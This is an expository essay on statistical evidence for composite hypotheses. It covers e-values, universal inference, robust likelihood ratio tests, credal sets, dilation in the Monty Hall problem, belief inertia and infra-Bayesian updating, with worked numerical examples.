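The e-value is lower than the generalized likelihood ratio whenever at least one of the seventeen patients has a successful outcome. The table gives some examples.

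| Successes among 17 | E-value | Generalized likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 2.6 | 7.2 |
| 9 | 33 | 91 |
| 10 | 166 | 464 |

A bettor could have made 91 dollars from nine successes only by putting the whole dollar on a rate of 9/17, and nobody could have known to choose that rate until the trial was over. Spreading the dollar evenly puts much of it on rates that turn out to fit badly, such as 0.9, which reduces the payoff by a factor of about 2.8.

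Another way to make the bet fair is to scale down the best-fitting ratio. Its expected value at a rate of 0.2 is 4.33, and lower rates give lower expected values because the ratio rises with the number of successes. Dividing by 4.33 therefore gives a valid e-value, which is 21 for nine successes. At least for these data, the division lowers the result by more than choosing the best-fitting rate afterwards raises it.

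The gap grows slowly as data accumulate. With ten times as many patients and the same proportion of successes, the evenly spread bet would return about an eighth of the best-fitting ratio. But that ratio would be around 4 × 10¹⁹, so the loss would hardly matter.

### Universal inference

In the trial, the proof depends on the fact that a rate of 0.2 is the hardest member of H0 to beat. Many composite hypotheses have no such obvious member. Universal inference, which Larry Wasserman and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids the problem by dividing by the highest likelihood in H0:

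$$U=\frac{\text{average likelihood over }H_1}{\text{highest likelihood in }H_0}.$$

If P is the true member of H0, its likelihood cannot exceed the highest likelihood in the set. U is therefore no larger than the same ratio with P's likelihood in the denominator, which is a fair bet against P. This proof needs no assumptions about sample size or the shape of the model. The generalized likelihood ratio uses the same denominator but loses the guarantee because it also maximizes the numerator.

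This generality helps, for example, in testing whether data come from a mixture of normal distributions. The usual large-sample theory for likelihood ratio tests does not cover such irregular models. In *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, Ramdas and Wang (2025) say the only method they know of is to construct an e-value by universal inference.

For nine successes, universal inference also gives 33, because the best-fitting rate in H0 is then 0.2. With no successes, the best-fitting rate is zero, and universal inference gives 0.001, while the previous formula gives an e-value of 0.056. Neither result is evidence against H0, so the difference doesn't matter in the trial, but it shows that universal inference can give a smaller e-value than necessary.

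### The best bet against a set

Larsson and his co-authors show that a best bet always exists when H1 is a single distribution Q. They call it the numeraire, a term from finance for the investment that serves as a unit for measuring others. If W* is the numeraire and W is any other e-value for H0, then

$$E_Q\!\left[\frac{W}{W^*}\right]\le 1.$$

So if Q is true, switching from the numeraire W* to another bet offers no expected gain relative to W*. This condition provably holds exactly when W* has the highest expected logarithm, so W* is also called log-optimal.

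The logarithm matters because winnings multiply from one patient to the next. Against a rate of 0.2, a bettor could buy tickets that pay five dollars for a success and nothing for a failure. If the true rate is 0.5, such a ticket has an expected payoff of $2.50, compared with $1.56 for the earlier ticket. But one failure would leave her with nothing to bet on later patients. The earlier ticket, which maximizes the expected logarithm, would multiply her money by about 1.25 per patient in the long run.

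Another way to find the numeraire is to choose one distribution, P*, to represent the null hypothesis. The relative entropy of Q from P is the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio of Q over P when Q is true. It measures how quickly data from Q would discredit P. P* is the representative with the lowest relative entropy, called the reverse information projection, and the numeraire is the likelihood ratio of Q over P*. For Q = 0.5, the relative entropy per patient is 0.22 from a rate of 0.2 and 0.51 from a rate of 0.1, so 0.2 represents H0.

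This also explains the choice of denominator for the evenly spread bet. Averaging over H1 gives a single distribution. With that average as Q, the best bet against 0.2 gives the result of 33. Larsson and colleagues prove that if the best bet against part of a null hypothesis is valid against all of it, it is also the best bet against all of it. The four-step proof above shows that this bet is valid against the whole null hypothesis, so the e-value of 33 is the numeraire for a uniform prior over H1.

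P* need not be a member of H0. Suppose someone checks a scale with a known weight. H0 is that the scale reads on average either 1 kilogram too high or 1 kilogram too low, with normal scatter and a standard deviation of 1 kilogram. Q is a standard Cauchy distribution, which is symmetric around zero and often produces very large errors. Larsson and colleagues show that the representative of H0 is an equal mixture of its two members, although H0 does not contain that mixture. If p₁ and p₂ are the two normal densities and q is the Cauchy density, the two methods give

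$$W^*=\frac{2q}{p_1+p_2},\qquad U=\frac{q}{\max(p_1,p_2)}.$$

For a reading 4 kilograms too high, the numeraire is 8.4 and universal inference gives 4.2. The two are equal at a reading of exactly zero, and the numeraire is larger at every other reading.

The same theory applies to sets too large for ordinary likelihood methods. Suppose café customers give ratings between 0 and 1, and H0 is that the average rating is at most 0.4, with no other restriction on how ratings vary. A ticket that pays 1 + λ(rating − 0.4) dollars is a fair bet for any λ from 0 to 2.5, since its expected payoff under H0 is at most $1. If the owner suspects that ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best choice is λ = 1.23, which makes the ticket pay between 51 cents and $1.74. She doesn't need a prior over all the distributions with an average of at most 0.4.

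A bet against H0 can have a positive expected logarithm under a distribution Q only if Q lies outside the effective null, the set of all distributions against which no e-value for H0 can provide evidence. This set includes H0 and mixtures of its members. For example, suppose the clinic publishes every success and an unknown share of its failures. If H0 allows any share, one of its members gives the same distribution of published results as a success rate of 0.5 with full publication, so no e-value for H0 can be expected to grow when the rate is 0.5 and everything is published. A bettor who wrongly assumes full publication, however, may become rich from selective reporting even though H0 is true.

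### When H1 is a set too

The numeraire requires a single alternative, so when H1 is a set, the bettor needs a way to spread her money across its members or move it between them. Two methods are common.

A mixture divides the money among the possible rates in advance, as the evenly spread bet does. Money on rates that predict the data well grows, so those rates make up a growing share of the total. The initial shares, or weights, resemble a Bayesian prior, and a Bayesian may choose them to match their beliefs, but the limit on misleading evidence holds for any weights. A poor choice makes the bet less likely to succeed when H1 is true, but no more likely to succeed when H0 is true.

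The plug-in method bets all the money on one estimate of the rate, which it updates after each patient using only the results so far. Suppose that after n patients with s successes, the investigators bet on a rate of (s + 1)/(n + 2). With universal inference, nine successes among seventeen patients then give an e-value of 27, regardless of the order of the successes. A uniform mixture over all rates from 0 to 1 gives the same e-value. In harder problems the two methods can differ, and a plug-in estimate may be much easier to compute.

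With a fixed data set, investigators can fit the alternative on one half and bet on the other. This split version of universal inference prevents them from choosing a bet using the data they are betting on, but only the second half contributes to the payoff.

Every Bayes factor with a proper prior under H1 is an e-value if H0 is simple, but most are not if H0 is composite, as the expected value of 9.8 in the trial shows. Chugg and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, each prior on H1 has one matching prior on H0 that makes the Bayes factor an e-value, so an analyst who wants an e-value can choose the prior on H1 but not the one on H0. In the trial, the matching prior puts all of H0's weight at 0.2.

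### Neighbourhoods of a model

A hypothesis can also specify a set because we don't fully trust the model. Suppose a suitcase weighs either 20 kilograms (H0) or 21 kilograms (H1), and the scale's readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 kilogram. If someone leans on the scale and it reads 40 kilograms, that reading favours H1 over H0 by a factor of nearly 300 million.

In 1965 the statistician Peter Huber proposed replacing each hypothesis with a neighbourhood that contains every distribution close to the original. One version measures closeness by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A neighbourhood of size ε around the 20-kilogram model then includes every distribution produced by replacing up to a share ε of the readings with arbitrary values.

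Huber found a least favourable pair, one distribution from each neighbourhood, that makes the two hypotheses hardest to tell apart. The likelihood ratio for this pair is the original ratio cut off at a lower limit c′ and an upper limit c″. A test that compares this ratio with fixed thresholds has its highest error probabilities under the pair, so any bound on those errors holds for every distribution in the two neighbourhoods. In 1973 Huber and Volker Strassen proved that such pairs exist for a wider class of sets, subject to technical conditions. The main one is that, for any events A and B, the highest probability the set allows for "A or B" plus the highest it allows for "A and B" is at most the sum of the highest it allows for A and for B.

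Huber did not explain how to set the thresholds for a chosen error rate. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, solve this by converting the truncated ratio r(x) into an e-value:

$$W(x)=\frac{r(x)}{E_{P_0}[r]+(c''-c')\,\varepsilon}.$$

Moving the distribution by at most ε in total variation can change the expected value of r by at most (c″ − c′)ε, because r always lies between c′ and c″. The denominator allows for the largest such change, so the expected payoff is at most 1 for every distribution in the neighbourhood of H0.

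With ε = 0.01, the calculated limits for the suitcase are about 0.21 and 4.9. After rescaling, no reading can multiply the bettor's money by more than about 4.8. The reading of 40 kilograms counts no more than any other reading high enough to reach the upper limit. If the readings are clean and the suitcase weighs 21 kilograms, this protection slows the growth of the bettor's money only slightly, from a factor of 1.65 per reading to about 1.53. In this example, ε must stay below about 0.19 so that the two neighbourhoods don't overlap.

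The method also works when the original hypotheses are composite. Saha and Ramdas represent H0 using the reverse information projection. They then truncate the likelihood ratio and replace the expected value in the denominator with the largest expected value under any member of H0. If H1 is composite, they plug in a robust estimate, such as a median, computed from earlier data. The error guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses each corruption after seeing all the earlier data.

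They also prove that, for simple hypotheses, the growth rate approaches the best uncorrupted rate as ε approaches zero. They do not know whether their bet is the best possible for a fixed ε. Investigators have to choose ε themselves, and the guarantee fails if the corruption exceeds it.

### Stopping early and combining studies

Chugg and colleagues describe a trial of fifty patients that gives a p-value of 0.1. This is promising but not conclusive, so the researchers' boss pays for thirty more patients. Computing a new p-value from all eighty is not valid, because the decision to continue depended on the first fifty. Standard methods for combining two p-values also fail, because they work only if the second batch would have been collected whatever the first result was.

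In a variation, the boss offers the money after hearing only that the result was promising, then withdraws the offer on learning that the p-value was 0.1. The researchers analyse the fifty patients they had planned to, but the p-value is still invalid if the trial would have continued after a different result. An e-value for the first fifty would still be valid. If the researchers stop, they report it, and if they continue, they multiply it by an e-value for the new patients.

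Multiplication works because the winnings from one study become the stake for the next. Under any member of H0, the expected payoff of the second bet is at most its stake, whatever happened in the first study. The researchers can use the first study's data to design the second bet.

The second trial of the new treatment, with five successes in seventeen patients, has an e-value of 0.44 if the investigators again spread their money evenly. Multiplying this by the first trial's 33 gives about 14.7, so the second trial reduces the evidence against H0, as it did with the generalized likelihood ratio. If the investigators instead leave their winnings on the rates that earned them, the combined payoff is 13.6, the same as for a single trial of 34 patients. Both figures are valid e-values. They differ because the investigators redistribute their money between trials in the first case but not in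 the second.

Investigators can multiply e-values if they are independent, or if each bet remains fair given the earlier results. When two e-values come from overlapping patients and nobody knows how they are related, the investigators can average them instead. The expected value of the average is at most 1 however strongly the e-values depend on each other. The investigators must choose the weights in advance, because putting all the weight on whichever e-value turned out larger would exaggerate the evidence.

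### Twenty-one criteria

Chugg and colleagues collect 21 properties that different schools of statistics want from a measure of evidence and compare e-values with older measures. The table shows counts of their verdicts for measures that can handle composite hypotheses. "Subjective" priors represent the analyst's beliefs, while "objective" priors follow from a formal rule.

| Measure | Largely met | Partly met | Not met |
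|---|---|---|---|
| P-value | 8 | 1 | 12 |
| Generalized likelihood ratio | 11 | 2 | 8 |
| Bayes factor, subjective priors | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| Bayes factor, objective priors | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Every e-value or e-process | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| At least one e-value or e-process | 19 | 2 | 0 |

Different e-values meet different criteria in the last row, and no single one meets them all. The paper claims that the criteria met by all e-values outnumber those met by any other measure for composite hypotheses. A simple count from its own table does not support this, because Bayes factors with subjective priors meet fourteen criteria and e-values as a class meet twelve.

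Which criteria each measure fails matters more than how many, and according to the paper, the list should not be treated as a scorecard. Bayes factors with subjective priors depend on the analyst's beliefs, do not in general limit how often evidence is misleading, and cannot assess one hypothesis without a rival. E-values limit how often evidence is misleading and can count against a single hypothesis. But some e-values, such as a bet that always returns the stake, never accumulate evidence however much data arrive.

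Some e-values also violate coherence, which requires that the evidence against a larger hypothesis not exceed the evidence against a smaller one that implies it. In the scale example, a reading 4 kilograms too high gives an e-value of 4.2 against "the scale reads 1 kilogram too high", but the numeraire against "1 kilogram too high or too low" is 8.4. The evidence against the weaker claim is twice as strong, although the weaker claim must be true whenever the stronger one is. In exchange, the numeraire is smaller than the e-value against "1 kilogram too high" for readings below zero. Universal inference gives 4.2 for both claims and is always coherent, so a user who cares about coherence may prefer it even though its e-value is never larger than the numeraire.

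### What a lost bet means

A small e-value need not support H0, because the bettor may have made a bad bet. Someone who puts the whole dollar on a success rate of 0.9 has 4.5 cents left after nine successes among seventeen patients. These data are strong evidence against 0.9, but they do not support "at most 0.2".

Even a sensible bet can lose when H0 is false. Three successes among seventeen patients reduce the evenly spread dollar to 15 cents, because most of the money was on rates well above 0.2. This loss does not show that the success rate is at most 0.2, since the same result has a probability of 0.232 at a rate of 0.21, almost the same as the 0.239 it has at 0.2.

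The investigators can use a small e-value as evidence for H0 only if the bet is reversible, meaning that the reciprocal of the e-value is a fair bet against every member of H1. The evenly spread bet in the trial is not reversible, because its reciprocal has an expected value of about 6.6 for rates just above 0.2. Chugg and colleagues add that even a reversible bet is not enough if the alternative behind it is not a serious hypothesis.

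Their example of such an alternative comes from data compression. Suppose a computer produces 1,000 bits that are meant to be fair coin flips, and a compression program encodes them in 980. For a suitable code, we can assign probability 2⁻ᴸ to each string that takes L bits to encode, and these probabilities add up to at most 1. The likelihood ratio is then 2⁻⁹⁸⁰/2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which gives an e-value of about a million against fair coin flips. This is excellent evidence that the bits are not random, but it doesn't justify concluding that the compression program's strange implied distribution produced them.

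### Many bets, one hypothesis

Different bettors can get very different e-values from the same trial. A dollar on 0.5 returns $89, a dollar on 0.3 returns $13, and a dollar on 0.8 returns $4. These are the likelihood ratios of single members of H1 over a rate of 0.2, so bettors still have to choose a member. But they have to choose before seeing the data, and the chance of a misleading payoff is limited whichever member they choose.

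Chugg and colleagues reply that p-values and Bayes factors also depend on choices. But they concede that users of p-values broadly agree that a good test has a high chance of rejecting H0 when it is false. Log-optimality is a similar standard for e-values, but it has less support and can be extended to composite alternatives in several ways.

I think the choice of bet is less of a problem for error control than for measuring evidence. A regulator who requires companies to register their bets knows that at most one harmless but useless drug in twenty will reach an e-value of 20, whatever bets they choose. But a registered payoff of 33 still depends on both the trial and the bet, so it does not establish that the evidence against H0 has a strength of 33 regardless of the bet.

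### The dispute over unobserved results

Whether an e-value conflicts with the likelihood principle depends on the bet, though the definition seems to conflict with it by averaging over results that did not occur. For three heads in twelve tosses, a uniform mixture over every probability of heads gives an e-value of 1.4 against a fair coin, whether the plan was to toss twelve times or to stop at the third head. Another option is to convert a p-value p into an e-value, for instance with the formula 1/(2√p). The p-values under the two plans are 0.073 and 0.033, which give e-values of 1.9 and 2.8, although the likelihood functions are proportional.

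Chugg and colleagues therefore distinguish a strict likelihood principle from a loose one. The strict version is the principle in its usual form, and many e-values violate it. The loose version requires only that a likelihood ratio with a member of H0 in the denominator should equal or exceed the measure of evidence. Every e-value satisfies this. For any member P with density p, the function

$$q(x)=\frac{p(x)\,W(x)}{E_P[W]}$$

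is itself a probability density whenever E_P[W] is positive. Since E_P[W] is at most 1, W cannot exceed q/p. Every e-value is therefore bounded by a likelihood ratio against each member of H0, though the alternative q may change from one member to the next.

A committed likelihoodist may find this unsatisfying, because the loose version permits the dependence on stopping plans that the strict version forbids. Chugg and colleagues place e-values between the two sides in the dispute over Birnbaum's theorem, because e-values are closely connected to likelihood ratios but using them doesn't require treating the likelihood ratio as the only measure of evidence.

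Even the e-processes that come closest to the strict principle are defined for a specified sequence of possible observations, and someone who has only the data may not know what that sequence was. A well-known example shows how p-values depend on observations that could have been made but weren't. An engineer measures the voltages of some electron tubes with a meter that cannot read above 10. All the readings are below 10, but the usual p-value is wrong because higher readings would have been cut off. The p-value would be right if she had a second meter ready for high voltages, but wrong again if that meter turned out to be broken. The likelihood ratio is the same in all three cases because it depends only on what she observed. Chugg and colleagues say it is unclear whether the definition of an e-process can be extended to remove its dependence on the specified sequence when the hypotheses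 are composite.

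## Learning from evidence while keeping the whole set

An investigator with no good reason to choose one member of a set, or one way of weighting the members, can keep them all and update each one. Investigators usually do this with a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that is closed (it includes its own limits) and convex (it includes every mixture of its members). If a forecaster's credal set includes a 20 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of rain, it also includes a 30 per cent chance.

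*The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much* (Benétreau-Dupin, 2014) describes the philosopher James Joyce's comparison of a credal set with a committee. Each member has precise probabilities and updates them by Bayes' theorem, using evidence that everyone accepts. The committee's opinions are the ones that all its members share. If every member thinks rain is more likely than snow, so does the committee, but if they disagree, it has no view on which is more likely.

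Conditioning every member in this way also produced the earlier ranges of Bayes factors. It requires no choice of prior within the set, but the ranges can change in strange ways as evidence arrives.

### Monty Hall with an unknown host

A game-show host has hidden a car behind one of three doors, each with probability 1/3, and goats behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host knows where the car is and always opens one of the other two doors to reveal a goat. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3, and if it is behind door 3, he has to open door 2. If it is behind door 1, he can open either, and he opens door 3 with probability q. The usual solution assumes q is 1/2, but here the contestant has no idea what q is.

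The host opens door 3. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the car is behind door 1 is now

$$\frac{\tfrac13 q}{\tfrac13 q+\tfrac13}=\frac{q}{1+q}.$$

This is 0 if q is 0, 1/3 if q is 1/2, and 1/2 if q is 1. If the host had opened door 2 instead, the probability would be (1 − q)/(2 − q), which also ranges from 0 to 1/2. Before he opened a door, every member of the credal set assigned door 1 a probability of 1/3. Afterwards their probabilities for door 1 differ widely, whichever door he opened.

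This effect is called dilation. Evidence dilates a range if the range becomes wider whichever result occurs. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied dilation in a 1993 paper. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017), a paper on rules for updating imprecise probabilities, uses Monty Hall as a test case.

Each member of the set updates in the ordinary way. If q is 0.8, the host opens door 3 in 60 per cent of games, which raises the probability of door 1 to 0.44. He opens door 2 in the other 40 per cent, which lowers it to 0.17. The average, weighted by how often he opens each door, is still 1/3. The range widens because the contestant doesn't know whether opening door 3 is evidence for door 1, as it is if q is above 1/2, or against it, as it is if q is below 1/2. Benétreau-Dupin calls this kind of ignorance unknown interaction, and distinguishes it from knowing that two things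 are unrelated.

Dilation need not prevent a decision. "The car is behind door 1" is a composite hypothesis under which the host opens door 3 with probability q, while under "the car is behind door 2" he opens it with probability 1. The evidence therefore does not favour door 1 over door 2 under any prior, and the contestant can switch without knowing q. She could also learn q by watching the same host in many games, since he opens door 3 in a fraction (1 + q)/3 of the games in which the contestant picks door 1.

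### Belief inertia

A range can also fail to narrow however much evidence arrives. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* develops Joyce's example of a coin whose bias is completely unknown. Joyce holds that a credal set should contain every distribution compatible with the evidence. Before the first toss, the evidence rules out no distribution, so the probability of heads could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the coin then lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. Each member of the set moves towards 1/2, but some were so heavily concentrated near 0 or 1 that they hardly move, and the range still covers everything between 0 and 1.

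Joyce mentions a possible remedy, though he does not endorse it. The set could exclude priors that start with an extreme probability of heads, and priors that give no weight to some interval of biases. Vallinder proves that this does not work. His proof uses beta distributions, which describe people who reason as if they had already seen α heads and β tails. After y heads in n tosses, such a person's probability of heads on the next toss is

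$$\frac{\alpha+y}{\alpha+\beta+n}.$$

Suppose the set excludes every prior that starts below 0.1 or above 0.9. A person with α = 5,100 and β = 900 starts at 0.85, so she remains in the set. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, she is at 5,600/7,000, or 0.8. For any number of tosses and any value between 0.1 and 0.9, some permitted prior ends at that value. Each person would eventually get close to the coin's true chance of heads if she kept tossing, but the set always includes someone who needs more tosses to get there.

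Vallinder suggests that learning becomes possible if α can be at most m times β, and β at most m times α, for some fixed m. This seems to be a mistake, because the condition limits only people's starting estimates. With m = 9, it still allows the person with 5,100 imaginary heads and 900 imaginary tails. Limiting the total, α + β, does work, though the analyst has to defend the limit. If the total can be at most 2, the range after the 1,000 tosses is 0.499 to 0.501, and if it can be at most 100, the range is 0.45 to 0.55.

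Vallinder's main argument is that inertia affects nearly all beliefs if a credal set must contain everything compatible with the evidence.

1. Before any evidence, very little constrains the set. One accepted constraint is that anyone who knows the chance of an event should adopt it as her probability. But this tells her what to think if she learns the chance, not what to think beforehand.
2. For any claim that could be true or false, the starting range is therefore as wide as possible.
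3. Learning the chance of an event, or the opinion of an expert, would narrow the range. But she rarely observes a chance directly, and her probability that someone is an expert starts with the widest possible range too. Even the symmetry of a coin helps only if she already knows that factors such as the time of day do not matter.
4. Almost every claim that her evidence does not settle outright therefore keeps the widest possible range.

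Joyce accepts inertia for the coin because he thinks someone who knows nothing about its bias also knows nothing about how tosses should change her opinion, and nobody can learn without some prior view on that. Accepting inertia is reasonable for one artificial coin, but much less reasonable when the question is whether a friend will order his usual curry. Vallinder concludes that people must stop requiring that the set contain everything compatible with the evidence. They can treat the choice of starting set as partly subjective, or add structure, for example by giving each member a weight that evidence can change. Benétreau-Dupin reports that statisticians who work with credal sets already exclude dogmatic priors and start from "near-ignorance" instead of complete ignorance.

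These replies raise a problem for Joyce's view in particular, because he objected to single priors for going beyond the evidence, and a restricted set also goes beyond it. Restricting the set still seems justified. A prior that takes thousands of tosses to shift represents a strong opinion about an unfamiliar coin, so including that prior does not make the set a better description of ignorance.

### Letting likelihood remove members

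Conditioning every member uses likelihoods within each member, but never to compare members. In the trial example, suppose that for each possible success rate, the credal set contains a member that is certain of that rate. Conditioning on nine successes among seventeen patients then leaves the range of rates unchanged. The member that is certain of 0.9 remains certain of it, although 0.5 fits the data about 2,000 times as well.

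In 1993 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler analysed the opposite extreme, maximum-likelihood updating, in which a person keeps only the members of the set that gave the evidence its highest probability and conditions those on the evidence. Kovach (2021) characterizes a family of rules between the two. A person discards members whose probability for the evidence falls below a threshold, then applies Bayes' theorem to the rest. The threshold can depend on the evidence. A very low threshold gives ordinary conditioning, and the highest possible one gives maximum-likelihood updating.

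In the Monty Hall problem, the probability that the host opens door 3 is (1 + q)/3, which is highest at q = 1. A threshold of 0.75 on the relative likelihood keeps every value of q for which this probability is at least three-quarters of its maximum, which means every q of at least 0.5.

| Rule, after door 3 opens | Hosts kept | Probability of door 1 | Probability that switching wins |
|---|---|---|---|
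| Condition every member | q from 0 to 1 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 to 1 |
| Relative likelihood of at least 0.75 | q from 0.5 to 1 | 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/2 to 2/3 |
| Maximum likelihood | q = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Both selective rules give narrower ranges, but the results are hard to defend. If door 2 opens instead, maximum-likelihood updating keeps only q = 0, and the probability of door 1 is again 1/2. The contestant therefore knows in advance that her probability for door 1 will rise from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever door opens, although no single value of q in the set would raise it in both cases.

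Vallinder objects that such rules discard possibilities that the evidence has not ruled out. The excluded host with q = 0 opens door 3 a third of the time, half as often as the best-fitting host. That is a likelihood ratio of 2, which is very weak evidence by Royall's benchmark of 8. Maximum-likelihood updating even discards q = 0.99, whose relative likelihood is 0.995. The threshold rule also often discards the true value of q. If that value is 0.4, the rule discards it whenever the host opens door 3, which is 47 per cent of the time.

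Vallinder adds that the order of the evidence can matter. Suppose the contestant plays two games with the same host and picks door 1 both times, and the host opens door 3 in one game and door 2 in the other. If he opens door 3 first, maximum-likelihood updating keeps only q = 1, and later evidence can't restore any other value. If he opens door 2 first, it keeps only q = 0. If she considers both games together, it keeps only q = 1/2. With the threshold of 0.75, she keeps values of q from 0.5 to 0.875 in the first order, from 0.125 to 0.5 in the second, and all values if she considers both games together.

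She can avoid this by returning to the original set each time and applying the threshold to the whole record, but she then has to remember the members she discarded. An absolute threshold may also remove every member. No host opens either door with probability above 2/3, so a threshold of 0.7 would remove all of them.

A much lower relative threshold is more defensible. In the trial, keeping every success rate whose likelihood is at least 1/8 of the maximum leaves the rates from 0.29 to 0.76, the same interval Zhang's method gave.

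### A ticket bought and regretted

A person with a credal set also needs a rule for making choices. Benétreau-Dupin lists several, including choosing the option with the highest worst-case expected value. If she updates by ordinary conditioning, this rule can lead her to abandon a plan that was favorable under every probability function in her set.

Suppose that before the host opens a door, someone offers the contestant a ticket that pays $1 if switching wins. Switching wins whenever the car is not behind door 1, so the ticket is worth about 67 cents for every q, and she buys it for 60 cents. Switching then wins with probability 1/(1 + q) if the host opens door 3 and 1/(2 − q) if he opens door 2. The worst case over q is 1/2 for either door, so she now values the ticket at 50 cents. If someone offers her 55 cents for it, she sells and loses 5 cents for certain. She would even pay to avoid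 seeing which door he opens.

Discarding members does not help here. The worst case for the ticket is also 1/2 under the 0.75 threshold and under maximum-likelihood updating.

The conflict depends on the decision rule as well as the updating. Under a rule due to the economist Truman Bewley, a person gives up what she has only if doing so is better under every member of her set. The contestant would buy the ticket, because it is worth more than 60 cents under every host, and she would keep it, because with a host for whom q = 0 it is certain to win after door 3 opens. Zierhut (2019), in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium*, reaches a general result of this kind for markets in which traders follow Bewley's rule. Conditioning every member guarantees that traders keep to their plans. Maximum-likelihood updating prevents new information from spreading uncertainty, but traders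 may then abandon their plans.

### Carrying the value of what did not happen

Infra-Bayesianism keeps the worst-case rule but changes how updating works. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed the framework, according to the podcast AXRP (2021), where Kosoy discussed it. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which they wrote under the names Diffractor and Vanessa, presents it as an answer to a basic problem for Bayesian learners, whose list of hypotheses may not include the truth. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For instance, a hypothesis about a stream of bits might be that every second bit is a fair coin flip and the others could be anything.

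After door 3 opens, the worst host for the contestant is the one with q = 1. But with that host, the ticket would have been certain to win if door 2 had opened. Ordinary conditioning leaves out this possible win, although it was part of the reason the ticket was worth 2/3 of a dollar.

An infra-Bayesian therefore represents each member of the set by a pair (m, b), where m gives the probabilities of the outcomes that are still possible, without rescaling them to add up to 1, and b is the expected payoff from outcomes that did not occur. In the example, the contestant plans to keep the ticket whichever door opens. After door 3 opens, b is 1/3 for every host, because there was a 1/3 chance that the host would open door 2 and switching would win. Keeping the ticket adds another 1/3, so the total is still 2/3 for every q. Selling it for 55 cents gives a total of 0.55 × (1 + q)/3 + 1/3, which is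 only 0.517 in the worst case, so she keeps it.

The general rule uses payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let E be the event observed, and let g be the payoff that a person would have received if E had not occurred, which may vary with the outcome. Write V(f, g) for the worst-case expected value, before the observation, of a plan that pays f if E occurs and g otherwise. The value of f after the observation is

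$$V(f\mid E)=\frac{V(f,g)-V(0,g)}{N_g(E)},\qquad N_g(E)=V(1,g)-V(0,g).$$

If the set contains a single distribution, this is the ordinary conditional expectation. The payoff g then adds the same amount to every option, so it cancels out. In a larger set, g does not cancel, because it affects which member is the worst case.

The formula guarantees dynamic consistency, meaning a plan that was best before learning E remains best afterwards. With g fixed, the update subtracts the same number from every option's value and divides the result by the same positive number, so the options rank after E exactly as the corresponding plans ranked before.

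The strength of this guarantee depends on the plan that supplies g. Suppose the contestant can sell the ticket for 55 cents after either door opens.

| If door 3 opens | If door 2 opens | Worst-case value of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | 0.667 |
| Keep | Sell | 0.517 |
| Sell | Keep | 0.517 |
| Sell | Sell | 0.55 |

If she assumes that she would have sold after door 2, updating leads her to sell after door 3 as well, because 0.55 is more than 0.517. She has to compare complete plans first to see that keeping the ticket in both cases is better.

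An equivalent update rule already appears in Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 work. The newer contribution is to combine it with the theory of reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn by acting. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy and Appel now recommend to beginners, covers the theory of learning mainly for credal sets. In this theory, an agent has a prior over several hypotheses, each of which allows a set of environments. If the true environment fits one of those hypotheses and the hypotheses are learnable, a suitable agent's long-run payoff will be at least about as high as the best worst-case payoff that hypothesis allows. The agent need not discover which environment in the set is the true one.

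### A likelihood that depends on the stakes

An infra-Bayesian with a prior over several set-valued hypotheses multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by its N_g(E), then rescales the weights to add up to 1. N_g(E) therefore takes the place of the likelihood in Bayes' theorem, and it equals the ordinary likelihood when the hypothesis is a single probability distribution.

For a composite hypothesis, it also depends on g. If g is a constant, the definition reduces to

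$$N_g(E)=(1-g)\times(\text{lowest likelihood in the set})+g\times(\text{highest likelihood in the set}).$$

Suppose one hypothesis is that the host could have any q, and another is that q is exactly 1/2. The likelihood of door 3 opening is between 1/3 and 2/3 under the first hypothesis and exactly 1/2 under the second. If a person would have received nothing had door 2 opened (g = 0), seeing door 3 open favours the second hypothesis by a factor of 1.5. If they would have received the best possible payoff (g = 1), it favours the first by a factor of 1.33. At g = 1/2, it favours neither.

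In the trial example, the lowest likelihood in each set is zero, because the observed results are impossible at a success rate of 0 or 1. When g is zero, comparing H1 with H0 gives zero divided by zero, as does the rule that compares the worst-fitting members. When g is any constant above zero, the ratio is 91, the generalized likelihood ratio. The infra-Bayesian update therefore includes both rules as special cases, and a person's stakes determine which one applies.

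*Elementary Infra-Bayesianism*, an informal essay, shows a related effect in a simulated search for a lost phone. Two bell curves represent rival opinions about where the phone is, and a blinking light supports one of them. With g at 0, both curves shift towards the light, and the one that predicted it better gains, much as in Bayes' theorem. With g at 1, the curve that predicted the light badly gains a great deal. The essay suggests that such caution may suit situations with catastrophic risks, but warns that noise could badly distort the updates. This single simplified example does not show how often the problem would arise.

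Royall separated the question of what the evidence shows from the question of what to do. N_g(E) concerns the second, because it measures how much a person's choices after E could still affect her worst-case result. Two people with the same hypotheses and data can get different ratios just because they would have won different prizes if E had not happened. This is acceptable in a method for keeping to good plans, but it means that N_g(E) can't serve as a shared measure of evidence.

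### When credal sets converge

A credal set can also stabilize under repeated updating. In *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?*, Caprio, Chau and Muandet (2025) study this for updating rules in general. They prove that a rule has at least one fixed point, meaning a set that the update leaves unchanged, if the space of outcomes is compact and a small change in the set before an update produces only a small change after it. (A finite list of outcomes is compact, and so is the interval from 0 to 1.) Rules with hard thresholds can fail the second condition, because a tiny change may push a member below the threshold.

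A credal set can be a fixed point of updating without anyone having learned anything. Suppose a coin's probability of heads lies somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9, and a credal set contains every prior over that interval. Updating on a toss changes almost every prior, but another prior in the set always updates to replace it, so the set as a whole stays the same, a form of stability called belief inertia.

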